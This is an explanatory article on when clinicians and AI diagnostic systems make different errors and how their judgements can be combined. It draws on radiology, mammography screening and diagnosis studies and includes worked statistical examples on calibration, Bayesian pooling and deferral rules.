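# Human and AI complementarity when AI errors differ from expert errors

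## What it means for a clinician and an AI to complement each other

Human–AI complementarity means that a person and an AI system make better decisions together than either would alone. Medicine is one of the main fields where researchers look for it. AI software reads mammograms, X-rays and CT scans, in some tests more accurately than the doctors who use it, but a doctor usually makes the final decision. The argument for this arrangement is largely that doctors and AI systems make different mistakes, so each can catch some of the other's. AI safety researchers hope the same will be true when people check AI outputs that are becoming too long and complex to judge without help.

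A human-AI team achieves complementarity only if it does better than both the human alone and the AI alone. If it does better than the human alone, whether or not it beats the AI, the result is augmentation. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which calls complementarity "synergy", illustrates the difference with an experiment that used several tasks and an AI that was 73% accurate on each. When participants had to spot fake hotel reviews, they scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI's help, which is a large augmentation but still below the AI's own score. On photographs of birds, they scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI, which is complementarity.

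A study can show augmentation, meaning that the team does better than the human alone, without showing complementarity, which requires the team to do better than the AI alone as well. For example, a trial that compares doctors with and without the software can show that the software helps the doctors, but it can't show whether the doctors improve on the software unless the software is also tested alone. Studies often omit that test. In *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), 1,955 effect sizes compare a team with a human, but only 171 of them come with a result for the AI alone. In those 171 comparisons, teams usually beat the human but not the better of the human and the AI. There are still good reasons to care only about augmentation, for instance where law or ethics rules out full automation.

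Whether a clinician and an AI complement each other also depends on how errors are counted. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) defines complementarity as a yes-or-no property of a team, relative to a particular task, dataset and measure of error. In *AI-assisted radiologists vs. standard double reading for rib fracture detection*, Sun, Fan and colleagues (2025) used CT scans from 243 chest-trauma patients to compare standard double reading, in which two radiologists interpret each scan, with the AI alone and with junior radiologists using the AI. Double reading identified 69.2% of the patients who had a fracture, the AI 95.7% and the assisted radiologists 94.2%, slightly fewer than the AI alone. However, the assisted radiologists raised no false alarms, while the AI raised three. They also detected the most individual fractures, 72.8% against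 70.6% for the AI and 51.0% for double reading. The differences between the assisted radiologists and the AI are small, and the study tested significance only for the comparisons with double reading.

### A worked example of 1,000 cases

Take 1,000 cases, each with a yes-or-no question such as whether a scan shows a fracture. A clinician and an AI answer every question separately, and someone then marks both sets of answers. Suppose the marks come out like this:

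| | AI right | AI wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician right | 730 | 70 | 800 |
| Clinician wrong | 140 | 60 | 200 |
| Total | 870 | 130 | 1,000 |

The AI is right on 730 + 140 = 870 cases, or 87%, and the clinician on 730 + 70 = 800, or 80%. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, name the two cells in which the clinician and the AI disagree. The opportunity is the share of cases on which the human is right and the AI is wrong, here 7%. The clinician could correct these AI errors. The risk is the share on which the human is wrong and the AI is right, here 14%, where the clinician's intervention could only do damage.

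Now imagine a referee who picks the correct answer whenever either party has it. Only the 60 cases that both got wrong would stay wrong, which gives an accuracy of 94%. This is the oracle ceiling, and the sum works from either side, as 87 + 7 or as 80 + 14. It follows that the referee's gain over the better party always equals the smaller of the opportunity and the risk, in this case 7 points. (The ceiling binds only a team that chooses between two existing answers. Where there are many possible diagnoses, a clinician and an AI that exchange information could settle on one that neither had proposed.)

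No such referee exists, so suppose the clinician reviews the AI's answers and keeps or changes each one. If the clinician corrects 40 of the 70 cases in the opportunity, wrongly overrides the AI on 55 of the 140 in the risk, and leaves the rest unchanged, the team scores 870 + 40 − 55 = 855, or 85.5%. That is 1.5 points worse than the AI alone, but researchers running a trial with no AI-only arm would count it as a success because it is 5.5 points better than the clinician alone.

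The team fell short of the ceiling because the clinician made two opposite kinds of mistake. On 30 cases, the clinician would have been right unaided but accepted a wrong answer from the AI. This is over-reliance, which clinical studies often call automation bias. On 55 cases, the clinician rejected a correct AI answer, which is under-reliance. The same person can make both mistakes, so a general instruction to trust the AI more, or less, will tend to reduce one and increase the other. The team needs the clinician to judge better when to override the AI. The clinician overrode it 95 times and was right on 40 of them, about 42%. If more than half of the overrides had been right, the team would have beaten the AI.

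Real figures can resemble the invented ones. *Enhancing Early Detection of Contralateral Breast Cancer in Breast Cancer Survivors* covers 454 cancers in women who had already had cancer in the other breast. On the mammograms, the AI and the radiologists both detected 205 of the cancers, the AI alone detected 66 (14.5%), the radiologists alone detected 38 (8.4%), and neither detected 145. The AI's sensitivity, meaning the share of cancers it detected, was 59.7%, and the radiologists' was 53.5%. A perfect referee, who always sided with whichever was right, would have reached 68%. Every woman in the comparison had cancer, so the figures leave out false alarms, which a referee would also have to tell apart from real cancers.

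The two accuracies alone do not determine these tables. If an AI is right 87% of the time and a clinician is right 80% of the time, the opportunity could range from zero, if the clinician fails wherever the AI fails, to 13%, if the clinician succeeds in all of those cases. If their errors were unrelated, both would fail on 13% of 20% of the cases, or 26 in 1,000. In the example, they both fail on 60. The extra 34 are error overlap, and some of it is expected because a blurred scan is hard for both of them.

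### Errors that differ in kind

Two parties can make the same kind of error on different cases. For example, two radiologists with the same training who each lose concentration at random moments would miss different fractures, and could catch some of each other's misses. Errors differ in kind when they have different causes. This matters for a team because one party may be able to recognise the cause of the other's errors.

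Radiologists can miss rib fractures that are barely displaced, and fatigue or a heavy workload may also lower their accuracy. Sun and colleagues found that double reading detected 46.9% of fresh fractures with little or no displacement, while the AI detected 85.3%. The radiologists' accuracy also varied with the time of day. It was 40.7% for reports filed between 9 and 11 a.m., when the most fractures came through, 63.5% between 11 a.m. and 1 p.m., and 49.4% after 5 p.m. The AI's accuracy did not vary significantly with the hour, but it fell with the patient's age, which made no difference to the radiologists' accuracy.

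The morning dip looks more like an effect of workload than of tiredness, and the wider evidence on tiredness is mixed. In an experiment reviewed by Taylor-Phillips and Stinton (2019) in *Fatigue in radiology*, 12 radiologists read bone X-rays both rested and after a night shift. Their score, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, fell from 0.926 to 0.806. In another experiment, the score fell only from 0.885 to 0.852 over an ordinary working day, and a trial with mammograms from more than a million women found no decline in cancer detection as readers worked through a batch. People also miss things when wide awake. In an experiment described in *Error and discrepancy in radiology*, 24 experienced radiologists searched CT scans for lung nodules, and 20 failed to report a picture of a gorilla, 48 times the size of the average nodule, that the researchers had inserted.

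The standard example of an error typical of AI involves chest drains. Doctors often insert a drainage tube to treat a pneumothorax, in which air gets between the lung and the chest wall and the lung collapses. X-rays that show a tube therefore tend to be labelled "pneumothorax" in training data, and a model can learn to respond to the tube. Zhao, Cornejo Merodio and colleagues (2026), in *From Clinical Intent to Clinical Model*, found that 40% of one model's false positives were on images with drains, compared with the 16% expected if drains played no role. If a patient's lung has re-expanded but the tube is still in place, such a model can flag a collapsed lung with high confidence, whereas a radiologist knows why the tube is there and can disregard it. A clinician identified drains as a likely source of error, and retraining the model with that in mind reduced the share of false positives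 on images with drains to 19%.

The same shortcut can hide a model's failure on the patients who matter most, those without a drain, whose pneumothorax a doctor may not yet have found. Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026), in *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, cite an earlier model that scored 0.940 on images with drains but only 0.770 on images without them, on the same scale from chance to perfect.

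General-purpose models of late 2026 have the same problem. In *Trick-or-Treat* (Banerjee, Lee and colleagues, 2026), GPT-6 Astra correctly described a harmless birthmark in a photograph, but called it bruising when the photograph came with a chest X-ray that suggested an injury. With mismatched X-rays like this, three leading models invented findings for 45–57.5% of photographs, up from 25–37.5%. The researchers designed the pairs to mislead and did not test doctors on them, so it is unclear how much they would mislead doctors too. Other AI errors have no obvious human counterpart. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) asked leading models of late 2025 about images without attaching any. The models confidently described the missing image more than 60% of the time on average, and in medical cases their descriptions leaned towards disease.

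In *An Exploration of Discrepant Recalls Between AI and Human Readers*, van Winkel, Sechopoulos and colleagues (2025) examined 26 breast cancers on which the AI and at least one reader had disagreed. The cancers the AI missed were smaller (median 9 mm) than those the readers missed (median 21 mm). The sample is tiny, but the pattern is the opposite of the one for rib fractures, so we can't assume that software catches the faint lesions and people supply the common sense.

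How often a clinician rescues the AI also depends on the kind of error. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, the second reader corrected 63% of the AI's false alarms caused by large benign calcium deposits, 46% of those caused by clusters of small ones, and 21% of those caused by benign masses. A single rescue rate, like the 40 out of 70 above, averages over errors that a specialist spots immediately and errors that most specialists would miss.

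### Confidence scores and the reference standard

When a clinician cannot see why an AI might be wrong, the AI's stated confidence may still give a warning. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches accuracy. If a model is perfectly calibrated, the answers it gives at 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. Discrimination is how well the confidence score ranks correct answers above incorrect ones. Researchers often measure it by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen incorrect one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Medical papers more often use AUROC to measure how well a model ranks patients with a disease above patients without it. A model may do that well and still give little indication of which of its answers are wrong.

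Better calibration need not mean better discrimination, as Shi and colleagues found in practice. Rescaling an AI's confidence scores can cure overconfidence without changing their order. If the AI in the worked example gave every answer a confidence of 87%, it would be perfectly calibrated, but its scores would be useless for finding the 130 errors. If it instead gave 99% to each right answer and 98% to each wrong one, it would be grossly overconfident about its errors, but a clinician could find them all by checking only the answers scored 98%.

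All these quantities depend on the reference standard being right. This standard is the answer against which a study marks both the human and the AI. Van Winkel and colleagues used tissue analysis or at least a year of follow-up. Sun and colleagues used two specialists, who agreed on each case after seeing the patient's history and other scans. When the human and the AI disagree on a yes-or-no question, exactly one of them is right, so an error in the standard moves the case from risk to opportunity or back. If the specialists were mistaken on 20 of the 70 cases in which the clinician seemed to correct the AI, the true opportunity would be 5% and the true risk 16%. A panel of doctors may well make some of the same mistakes as the doctor being tested, which would make that doctor look more accurate than they are. Labels in large archives can be much worse than a panel's. For example, Pedersen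 and colleagues found a skull X-ray with labels for lung disease.

### Assistance, routing and aggregation

The clinician's review in the worked example is a form of assistance, which means showing a person the AI's output before they decide. Assistance is by far the most common design in experiments. It changes the clinician's own answers, so an opportunity measured on unaided clinicians may shrink once they see the AI's output.

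Routing uses a rule, usually based on confidence, to send each case to either the human or the AI. A hospital might accept the AI's answer unless the AI's confidence falls below a threshold. This rule can work only as well as the confidence score separates the AI's correct answers from its incorrect ones.

Aggregation combines answers that the human and the AI gave independently, for example by a weighted vote. This protects the clinician's judgement from the AI's influence, but it requires a full human reading of every case. With one clinician, one AI and a yes-or-no question, fixed weights would let the party with the larger weight decide every disagreement, so the weights have to vary with how confident each party is.

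## When theory says a pair can beat both of its members

A clinician and an AI can together beat the better of the two only if each is sometimes right where the other is wrong. Even the perfect referee in the worked example improves on the better of the two by no more than the smaller of the opportunity and the risk, because the more accurate party makes fewer errors for the other to correct.

Shi and colleagues show that error overlap reduces the opportunity and the risk by the same amount. If the errors in the worked example had been unrelated, the opportunity would have been 80% of 13%, or 10.4%, and the risk 87% of 20%, or 17.4%. The 34 extra shared errors lower each by 3.4 percentage points, to 7% and 14%.

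Different errors are necessary for a gain but not sufficient. If the referee settles the 210 disagreements by tossing a coin, the team gets about 730 + 105 = 835 cases right, or 83.5%. That is halfway between the clinician's accuracy and the AI's, so it is worse than the AI alone. To beat the AI, the referee must side with the clinician more often when the clinician is right than when the clinician is wrong. That takes information about the case, such as a confidence score or each party's record on similar scans.

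### Trust has to vary from case to case

Donahue, Chouldechova and Kenthapadi (2022), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration*, worked out how much the trust placed in each party has to vary for the pair to beat both of its members. They divide cases into types, and each party has a fixed average error on each type. They assume that the team's error on a type depends only on the two parties' errors on that type and always lies between them. The team's error on each type is then a weighted average of the two, with a weight on the clinician that may differ from type to type.

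Under these assumptions, complementarity is impossible if the weight is the same for every type. It is also impossible if one party is at least as good as the other on every type, or if neither party's error varies between types. In their example, doctors grade the severity of a disease from 0 to 5, and half the patients are of each type:

| | Clinician's error | AI's error | Weight on clinician | Team's error |
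|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Mild contrast:** type 1 | 1.00 | 0.35 | 25% | 0.51 |
| type 2 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 75% | 0.54 |
| average | 0.75 | 0.50 | 50% | 0.53 |
| **Sharp contrast:** type 1 | 1.15 | 0.20 | 25% | 0.44 |
| type 2 | 0.35 | 0.80 | 75% | 0.46 |
| average | 0.75 | 0.50 | 50% | 0.45 |

The average errors and the weights are the same in both halves of the table, and in both the team leans towards the better party. Only the sharp contrast produces a team that beats the AI's 0.50. The general condition, when the AI is the better party on average, is

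(clinician's average error − AI's average error) × average weight on clinician < covariance of that weight with (AI's error − clinician's error).

The covariance measures how strongly trust in the clinician rises where the AI does relatively badly. The left side is 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125 in both halves of the table. The right side is 0.1 with the mild contrast, which is below 0.125, and 0.175 with the sharp contrast, which is above it. The covariance must be larger if the AI has a larger lead or if the pair relies more on the clinician overall.

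A team can beat both of its members even when both struggle with the same cases. In another example from Donahue and colleagues, the clinician and the AI both do worse on type 1, as they might on blurred scans, and the team's error is still 0.45, because the clinician's error varies far more than the AI's. But under the same assumptions, any team that achieves complementarity does worse than the unaided clinician on at least one type of patient. In the example with the sharp contrast, the error on type 2 patients rises from 0.35 to 0.46 when the clinician works with the AI.

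The assumption that a team's error lies between its two members' errors suits a team that picks one of two answers, but it is too strict for numerical estimates. If a clinician and an AI measure a tumour with equally large but unrelated errors, averaging their measurements halves the mean squared error on every type of case, without changing the weight given to each.

### Adding evidence, and counting it twice

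Two parties that give probabilities can also pool their evidence. Bayes' rule is easiest to apply in odds, where 80% is 4 to 1. Each piece of evidence has a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the patient has the disease than if not. If the two parties' evidence is independent, meaning that among patients with the same true diagnosis one party's evidence doesn't help to predict the other's, the ratios multiply:

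odds given both = prior odds × clinician's ratio × AI's ratio.

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so combining independent opinions means adding log-odds and counting the prior once.

Suppose the prior odds are even, and the clinician and the AI each conclude that the probability of disease is 80%, so each has a likelihood ratio of 4. If their evidence is independent, the joint odds are 4 × 4 = 16 to 1, a probability of 94%. If both reacted to the same feature of the same scan, they have only one piece of evidence between them, and the probability stays at 80%. Both report 80% in either case, so nobody can tell from their reports alone whether the combined probability should be 80% or 94%.

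The difference matters most for rare diseases. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a disease that affects one person in 1,000. The clinician and the AI each flag 70% of the people who have it and 1% of those who don't. One flag raises the probability of disease to only 6.5%, but two independent flags raise it to 83.1%, which might justify treatment. If the same feature always triggers both flags, the probability is still 6.5%, and a doctor who treats everyone flagged twice would treat about 14 healthy people for every sick one.

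Most real pairs fall between these extremes. Amin and colleagues model the clinician and the AI as drawing clues from a common pool, and define an overlap coefficient as the share of the AI's clues that the clinician already has. Only the remaining clues help the clinician. If a better AI draws more clues at random from the same pool, the clinician will already have about the same share of them, so in this model overlap depends more on the medical field than on the generation of AI. Overlap would change if the AI gained access to a new kind of data, or if clinicians started attending to different things.

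### The accuracy gap and the correlation

Anyone combining two opinions needs to know how much they depend on each other. *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2022) estimated this for 145 people and five image-recognition networks that sorted 4,800 distorted photographs into 16 categories. Its model assumes that the person and the network each have a hidden score for every category, which tends to be higher for the correct one. Their scores are correlated, since a smudge that raises one's score for "bear" may well raise the other's too. The network reports a probability for every category, while the person reports one answer and a confidence of low, medium or high. The model uses photographs with known answers to estimate how informative each one's scores are and how closely they are correlated, then calculates the most probable category for each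 new photograph.

The correlation was about 0.4 between a person and a network, about 0.7 between two people, and 0.65 to 0.75 between two networks. Much of the information about whom to believe came from confidence ratings. On the most distorted photographs, combining the two parties' answers alone gave 63.6% accuracy. Adding both parties' confidence raised that to 72.2%, and correcting for the categories each party tends to confuse raised it to 74.8%.

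The theory behind the model shows what limits the gain. Write *h* and *m* for how far the person's and the machine's average score for the correct category stands above the noise, and ρ for the correlation. The corresponding strength *r* of the best combination satisfies

r² = (h² + m² − 2ρhm) / (1 − ρ²).

If the machine is the stronger party, subtracting m² gives the improvement over the machine alone, which is (h − ρm)² / (1 − ρ²). This falls to zero when the correlation equals h/m, the ratio of the weaker party's strength to the stronger's. Applied to a yes-or-no question with an AI that is 87% accurate and a clinician who is 80% accurate, the formula gives 92.0% for uncorrelated scores, 88.6% for a correlation of 0.4, and 87.0% for a correlation of 0.7. A clinician who is only 70% accurate adds almost nothing at a correlation of 0.4. Even these figures are optimistic, because they assume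 that the combiner sees both hidden scores exactly. (When the correlation exceeds h/m, the gain reappears, because the best combination then uses the weaker party's score to cancel out some of the error that the two share.)

Steyvers and colleagues use "complementarity" differently, to mean that a person and a machine together do better than two people and better than two machines. This is usually a harder test than beating each member alone, since any second opinion tends to help. They found that a mixed pair meets this standard only when the person and the machine are similarly accurate, and that the more correlated the two are, the closer their accuracy must be. Adding a machine somewhat less accurate than a person can still help more than adding a second person, because the machine's errors are less like the first person's.

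### When the clinician weighs the evidence wrongly

In most clinics no statistical model does the combining, and the clinician does it by judgement. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, describe how this can go wrong, using a rule adapted from the economist David Grether:

log-odds after seeing the AI = d × log-odds from own evidence + b × log of the AI's likelihood ratio.

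An ideal reasoner sets both weights to 1 and calculates the AI's likelihood ratio given what they already know. A clinician can depart from this by choosing the wrong weights or by treating the AI's evidence as independent when it isn't.

Underweighting the AI is a milder mistake than overweighting it. Suppose a clinician's own evidence gives odds of 1 to 2, so the clinician would rule the disease out, and the AI adds new evidence with a likelihood ratio of 8. The correct odds are then 4 to 1, or 80%. A clinician who gives the AI half weight multiplies the odds by the square root of 8 and reaches 59%, which is too low but still changes the diagnosis. If the AI's ratio were only 3, the correct probability would be 60%, but this clinician would reach 46% and keep the original diagnosis, doing no better or worse than without the AI. As long as clinicians give their own evidence full weight,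 underweighting the AI leaves them between their unaided belief and the correct one, so they change their decision only when the correct belief would also change it. Clinicians who overweight the AI can overshoot the correct belief and change a decision they should have kept.

Ignoring dependence can make even good advice harmful. Suppose that, from even odds, a shadow on an X-ray raises the odds of pneumonia to 4 to 1, and the patient's history then lowers them to 1 to 2, or 33%. The AI sees only the X-ray, responds to the same shadow and reports 80%. This adds no information, so the clinician should stay at 33%. A clinician who treats the report as fresh evidence multiplies the odds by 4 again, reaches 67%, and abandons a diagnosis of no pneumonia that would have been right two times in three. Ignoring dependence can even move the clinician in the wrong direction. If the shadow looks so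 ominous that an AI reading it should have reported 95%, a report of 60% can be evidence against pneumonia, but the clinician would count it as evidence for pneumonia.

The two mistakes can partly cancel each other out. In the pneumonia example, a clinician who ignored the dependence but gave the AI only a quarter of its proper weight would move from 33% to 41% and keep the right diagnosis. Agarwal and colleagues found that radiologists made both mistakes and gave the AI about a quarter of its proper weight. So teaching clinicians to trust an accurate AI more, without teaching them what information it already had, could make some of their decisions worse.

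Amin and colleagues worked out what happens as AI improves when a person's only mistake is to ignore the dependence. With little overlap, the AI's advice helps from the start. With moderate overlap, a weak AI does harm because the double counting outweighs the new information, and only a stronger AI helps. With heavy overlap, the best arrangement is always either the person alone or the AI alone. In all three cases, a good enough AI does better alone than with the person, unless people get better at using its advice.

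### What confidence scores cannot guarantee

One might hope that two well-calibrated parties could avoid all this by following a sensible rule, such as going with whoever is more confident. Calibration is not enough, as an invented group of 100 patients shows:

| Patients | Clinician's probability of disease | AI's probability of disease | Patients with the disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 80% | 80% | 60 |
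| 10 | 40% | 40% | 10 |
| 15 | 80% | 40% | 0 |
| 15 | 40% | 80% | 0 |

Suppose a clinician and an AI assess the same 100 patients, and both are perfectly calibrated. Each gives an 80% chance of disease to 75 patients, of whom 60 have it, and a 40% chance to the other 25, of whom 10 have it. Each gets 75 patients right by answering "yes" above 50%. They give the same probability for 70 patients, all of whom have the disease, and different probabilities for 30, none of whom have it. If the more confident party decides, the team answers "yes" in all 30 disagreements and gets only 60 patients right. Averaging the probabilities or adding the log-odds gives the same result. Someone who knew this pattern would answer "yes" whenever the two agreed and "no" whenever they disagreed, and would get all 100 right.

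Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024), in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, studied fixed rules that turn calibrated parties' stated probabilities into an answer to a yes-or-no question, without knowing how the parties' predictions and the outcomes are related. They proved that if such a rule is guaranteed never to do worse than the *less* accurate party, it must always follow the same party, except that it may follow another party who is completely certain. A calibrated party who states 100% is always right, whereas one who states 95% may be mostly wrong on the cases where the other disagrees.

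The exception suggests letting one party decide and the other overrule only obvious mistakes. A radiologist who overrules the AI knowing that a chest drain caused its error comes close to this, though few clinical judgements are as certain as the theorem requires.

The theorem is about the worst case, so it doesn't show that averaging or following the more confident party usually fails. Steyvers and colleagues combined both parties' answers and confidence, and this worked well, but their model had learned how the two parties' scores were related from photographs with known answers. According to Peng and colleagues, the theorem doesn't apply if the parties' predictions are independent, or if someone has records of both parties' predictions alongside the true outcomes. Nobody can guarantee independence when a clinician and an AI read the same scan.

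Partial knowledge may be enough to guarantee augmentation, meaning that the combination beats the person alone, though not necessarily the AI. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (Byun and Wilder, 2026) considers a forecaster who knows how good their own forecasts are and how they relate to the AI's, but not how accurate the AI is. If the two sets of errors are uncorrelated or negatively correlated, and the AI's forecasts have at least some known minimum covariance with the truth, then putting a small fixed weight on the AI is certain to help. If the errors are positively correlated, their covariance must be smaller than that minimum multiplied by the share of the variation in the forecaster's own predictions that is noise. An AI may therefore be certain to help a poor forecaster but not a good one. Byun and Wilder found positively correlated errors between people and language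 models on real forecasting and social science questions. Asking the models to look for factors that others might have missed reduced the correlation but did not consistently remove it.

### Learning to defer

A program can learn whether to rely on the AI or the person for each case if there are records of both their answers and the true outcomes. Computer scientists call this learning to defer. The program produces an AI model that answers cases and a rule that decides which cases go to a person instead. The goal is to minimise total errors, counting the AI's errors on the cases it keeps and the person's errors on the rest. The ideal rule hands over a case whenever the person is more likely than the AI to be right, given everything the program can observe about the case. In 2020, Hussein Mozannar and David Sontag developed a method for training the model and the rule together, so that the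 model can specialise in the cases it will keep.

For example, suppose that 100 of the 1,000 scans in the worked example show a chest drain, and that the AI reads 60 of those correctly and the clinician 85. Handing those scans to the clinician raises the team's score from 870 to 895, or 89.5%, which is about a third of the way from the AI's accuracy to the oracle ceiling of 94%. The clinician reads only 100 scans instead of 1,000.

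Amin and colleagues point out that learning to defer takes the person's decisions as given. The person doesn't see the AI's output on deferred cases, so they can't double-count evidence, but they also can't learn from the AI. Agarwal and colleagues therefore pose a broader problem, in which each case can go to the AI alone, to the clinician alone, or to the clinician with the AI's prediction. The aim is to minimise errors and clinicians' time together. If clinicians were ideal reasoners and reading the AI's output took no extra time, there would be no reason to withhold it, but withholding it can be the best choice when clinicians double-count evidence.

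Treating human skill as fixed is a stronger assumption. The deferral rule is trained on clinicians' past performance on an ordinary mix of cases, but using the rule changes that mix. A radiologist who now reads mostly scans with chest drains might improve with practice, or might lose skill on the scans that the AI has taken over. People's skill at checking an AI can also change over time. If the clinician's accuracy on scans with drains fell from 85% to 60%, deferring those scans to the clinician would gain nothing, but the rule would keep doing so until someone retrained it on new records.

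## Comparing and combining recorded answers from clinicians and AI

Researchers can measure how far clinicians and AI systems share errors by collecting the answers each gave separately to the same cases and filling in a table like the one for the 1,000-case example. This doesn't require the two to work together. From the same records, researchers can also calculate what a vote, a tie-break or a routing rule would have scored.

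### Error consistency

Two accurate judges will agree on most cases however differently they work, so their raw rate of agreement is a poor guide to how much error they share. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, proposed a corrected measure, error consistency. It applies Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic for agreement, to whether each answer was right or wrong. Observed agreement is the share of cases that both judges got right or both got wrong. Expected agreement is what that share would be if their errors were unrelated. For judges with accuracies *p* and *q*,

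expected agreement = *pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)

kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

Kappa is zero when errors are unrelated, positive when they coincide more often than expected by chance, and negative when they coincide less often. In the 1,000-case example, the clinician and the AI are both right on 730 cases and both wrong on 60, so observed agreement is 0.79. Expected agreement is 0.80 × 0.87 + 0.20 × 0.13 = 0.722, so kappa is 0.068 / 0.278, or about 0.24. Kappa could not reach 1 with these accuracies because the clinician makes more errors than the AI. It would be 0.75 if the clinician were wrong wherever the AI was wrong, leaving no opportunity for the clinician to correct the AI, and −0.19 if they were never wrong together.

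Geirhos and colleagues compared people with image-recognition networks on 1,280 pictures that combined the shape of one object with the surface texture of another. Kappa averaged 0.33 between two people, 0.07 between a person and ResNet-50, a standard network, and 0.71 between ResNet-50 and a network modelled on the primate brain. Networks trained on ordinary photographs rely heavily on texture, whereas people rely on shape, much as a chest X-ray model can rely on a drainage tube. But these pictures were designed to make shape and texture conflict, and on plain silhouettes the more accurate networks made errors more like people's. A kappa therefore describes a pair of judges on a particular set of cases and may not carry over to another set.

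Kappa estimates are also noisy. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) concludes that the gap between people and machines is probably real, but that the measure is often too unstable to tell models apart. In the example, the 95% confidence interval for the kappa of 0.24 runs from about 0.17 to 0.32 with 1,000 cases, and from about 0.06 to 0.43 with 150.

This is awkward for hospitals that want to check an AI system before buying it. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) proposes that each hospital run the AI on its own past cases and count the errors it shares with clinicians. The paper suggests, as an example, rejecting a system if shared errors exceed 1.2 times the number expected if the AI's and clinicians' errors were unrelated. In the 1,000-case example, the ratio is 60 to 26, or 2.3. An audit could be required to show with confidence that a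 system was under the limit. At the error rates the paper assumes, a system whose errors were unrelated to the clinicians' would then pass only 3% of audits with 1,000 cases and 60% of audits with 20,000. Amoei and colleagues know of no hospital that has published such a count for a language model it was deploying. The evidence comes instead from screening archives, test cases and a diagnosis app.

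### Cancers that one side finds and the other misses

Breast screening has unusually good records, because archives hold both the radiologists' readings and the later diagnoses. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, the AI missed 8 of 95 cancers, and those 8 averaged 10.4 mm. The 15 cancers that at least one human first reader missed averaged 16.2 mm. The two counts are not directly comparable, because several people read each case and a single miss was enough for a cancer to be counted. Still, the size difference is in the same direction as the one van Winkel and colleagues found.

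The types of cancer that the AI and the readers missed also differed. Seven of the AI's eight misses were distinct masses, compared with seven of the readers' 15. Another four of the readers' misses were areas where one breast only looked denser than the other. Six of the readers' 15 misses were invasive lobular cancers, which tend to grow in thin strands and made up only 16% of the whole sample. *Enhancing Early Detection of Contralateral Breast Cancer in Breast Cancer Survivors* gives weak evidence of a similar pattern for lobular cancers, which were 8 of the 66 cancers that only the AI detected and 1 of the 38 that only the radiologists detected. The AI's misses were more common among women whose earlier surgery had conserved the breast. These numbers are small, so any of these patterns could weaken in a larger sample.

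Van Winkel and colleagues showed their 26 disputed cancers to 14 radiologists. The radiologists judged malignancy very likely in 33% of their readings of cancers that human readers had missed, and in 20% of their readings of cancers that the AI had missed. The difference was not statistically significant. If it is real, the AI can correct radiologists more easily than they can correct it, because radiologists will often recognise an overlooked cancer when the AI points to it, but will have less evidence for overruling the AI about a faint lesion.

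*Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system, including 1,017,208 mammography screening examinations* reports results from a much larger dataset, collected in Norway. Only 1.8% of the cancers that radiologists found at screening were among the 70% of examinations with the lowest AI scores. Of the interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screening rounds after radiologists have found no cancer, 38% were among the 10% of examinations with the highest scores. The AI might have caught some of these earlier, but the researchers did not check whether it had marked the right place, and recalling the top 10% would have meant recalling women after about 100,000 examinations. Archived records can also undercount the cancers AI would find. A woman usually has a biopsy only if radiologists recall her, so a cancer that the AI alone would have found is recorded only if it is diagnosed later.

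### Forty thousand diagnoses

Reading a mammogram is close to answering a yes-or-no question, but diagnosing a patient from a written history can mean choosing among thousands of possible answers. In *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025) studied 2,133 written cases from the Human Diagnosis Project, an online platform where doctors post and solve cases. The data included 40,762 lists of diagnoses from physicians, more than half of whom were still in specialist training. Five language models from early 2024, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, were given the same case descriptions and ranked their five most probable diagnoses.

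To combine these answers, software has to treat "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" as the same diagnosis. Zöller and colleagues mapped each answer to SNOMED CT, a medical vocabulary that groups synonyms under one code. After a program had standardised the wording, 84% of the physicians' diagnoses and 78% of the models' matched an entry exactly. A second program assigned each of the rest to the entry closest in meaning. For diagnoses that had matched exactly, this second program gave the same code 99.4% of the time, but it may do worse on the harder wordings that had no exact match.

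Each diagnosis then earned one point for first place, half a point for second, a third of a point for third, and so on. The researchers multiplied these points by a weight for the physician or model that gave the answer, then added them up. They learned the weights on a fifth of the cases and tested them on the rest. Being right increased a weight, and increased it more when others in the group were wrong. Each model had its own weight, but physicians shared one because many had solved only a few cases.

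Ranked lists let even a single physician and a single model correct each other. Suppose the two have equal weight and each diagnosis scores one divided by its rank. The physician ranks pulmonary embolism first and pneumonia second, while the model ranks pneumonia first, pericarditis second and embolism third. Pneumonia gets 1.5 points and embolism 1.33, so the combined answer is pneumonia. The physician's second choice decides the result, without confidence ratings from either. A yes-or-no question has no second choice to use in this way.

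Four of the five models beat the average physician, and all five combined beat 85% of physicians. Adding one model to a physician, or to a group of physicians, consistently improved accuracy. Even the weakest model, which was less accurate than the average physician, usually helped slightly. Adding the best or second-best model to a group helped more than adding another physician. Adding one physician also improved every model, most of all the weakest. Physicians and models were therefore complementary, since a physician and a model together did better than either alone.

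The error counts explain why. Depending on the model, the correct diagnosis was missing from its list in 34% to 54% of cases. In 30% to 38% of those cases, an individual physician had listed it, usually in first place. For the model that missed the fewest, the reported percentages imply roughly this table:

| | Model listed the correct diagnosis | Model did not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physician listed it | 41% | 10% | 51% |
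| Physician did not | 25% | 24% | 49% |
| Total | 66% | 34% | 100% |

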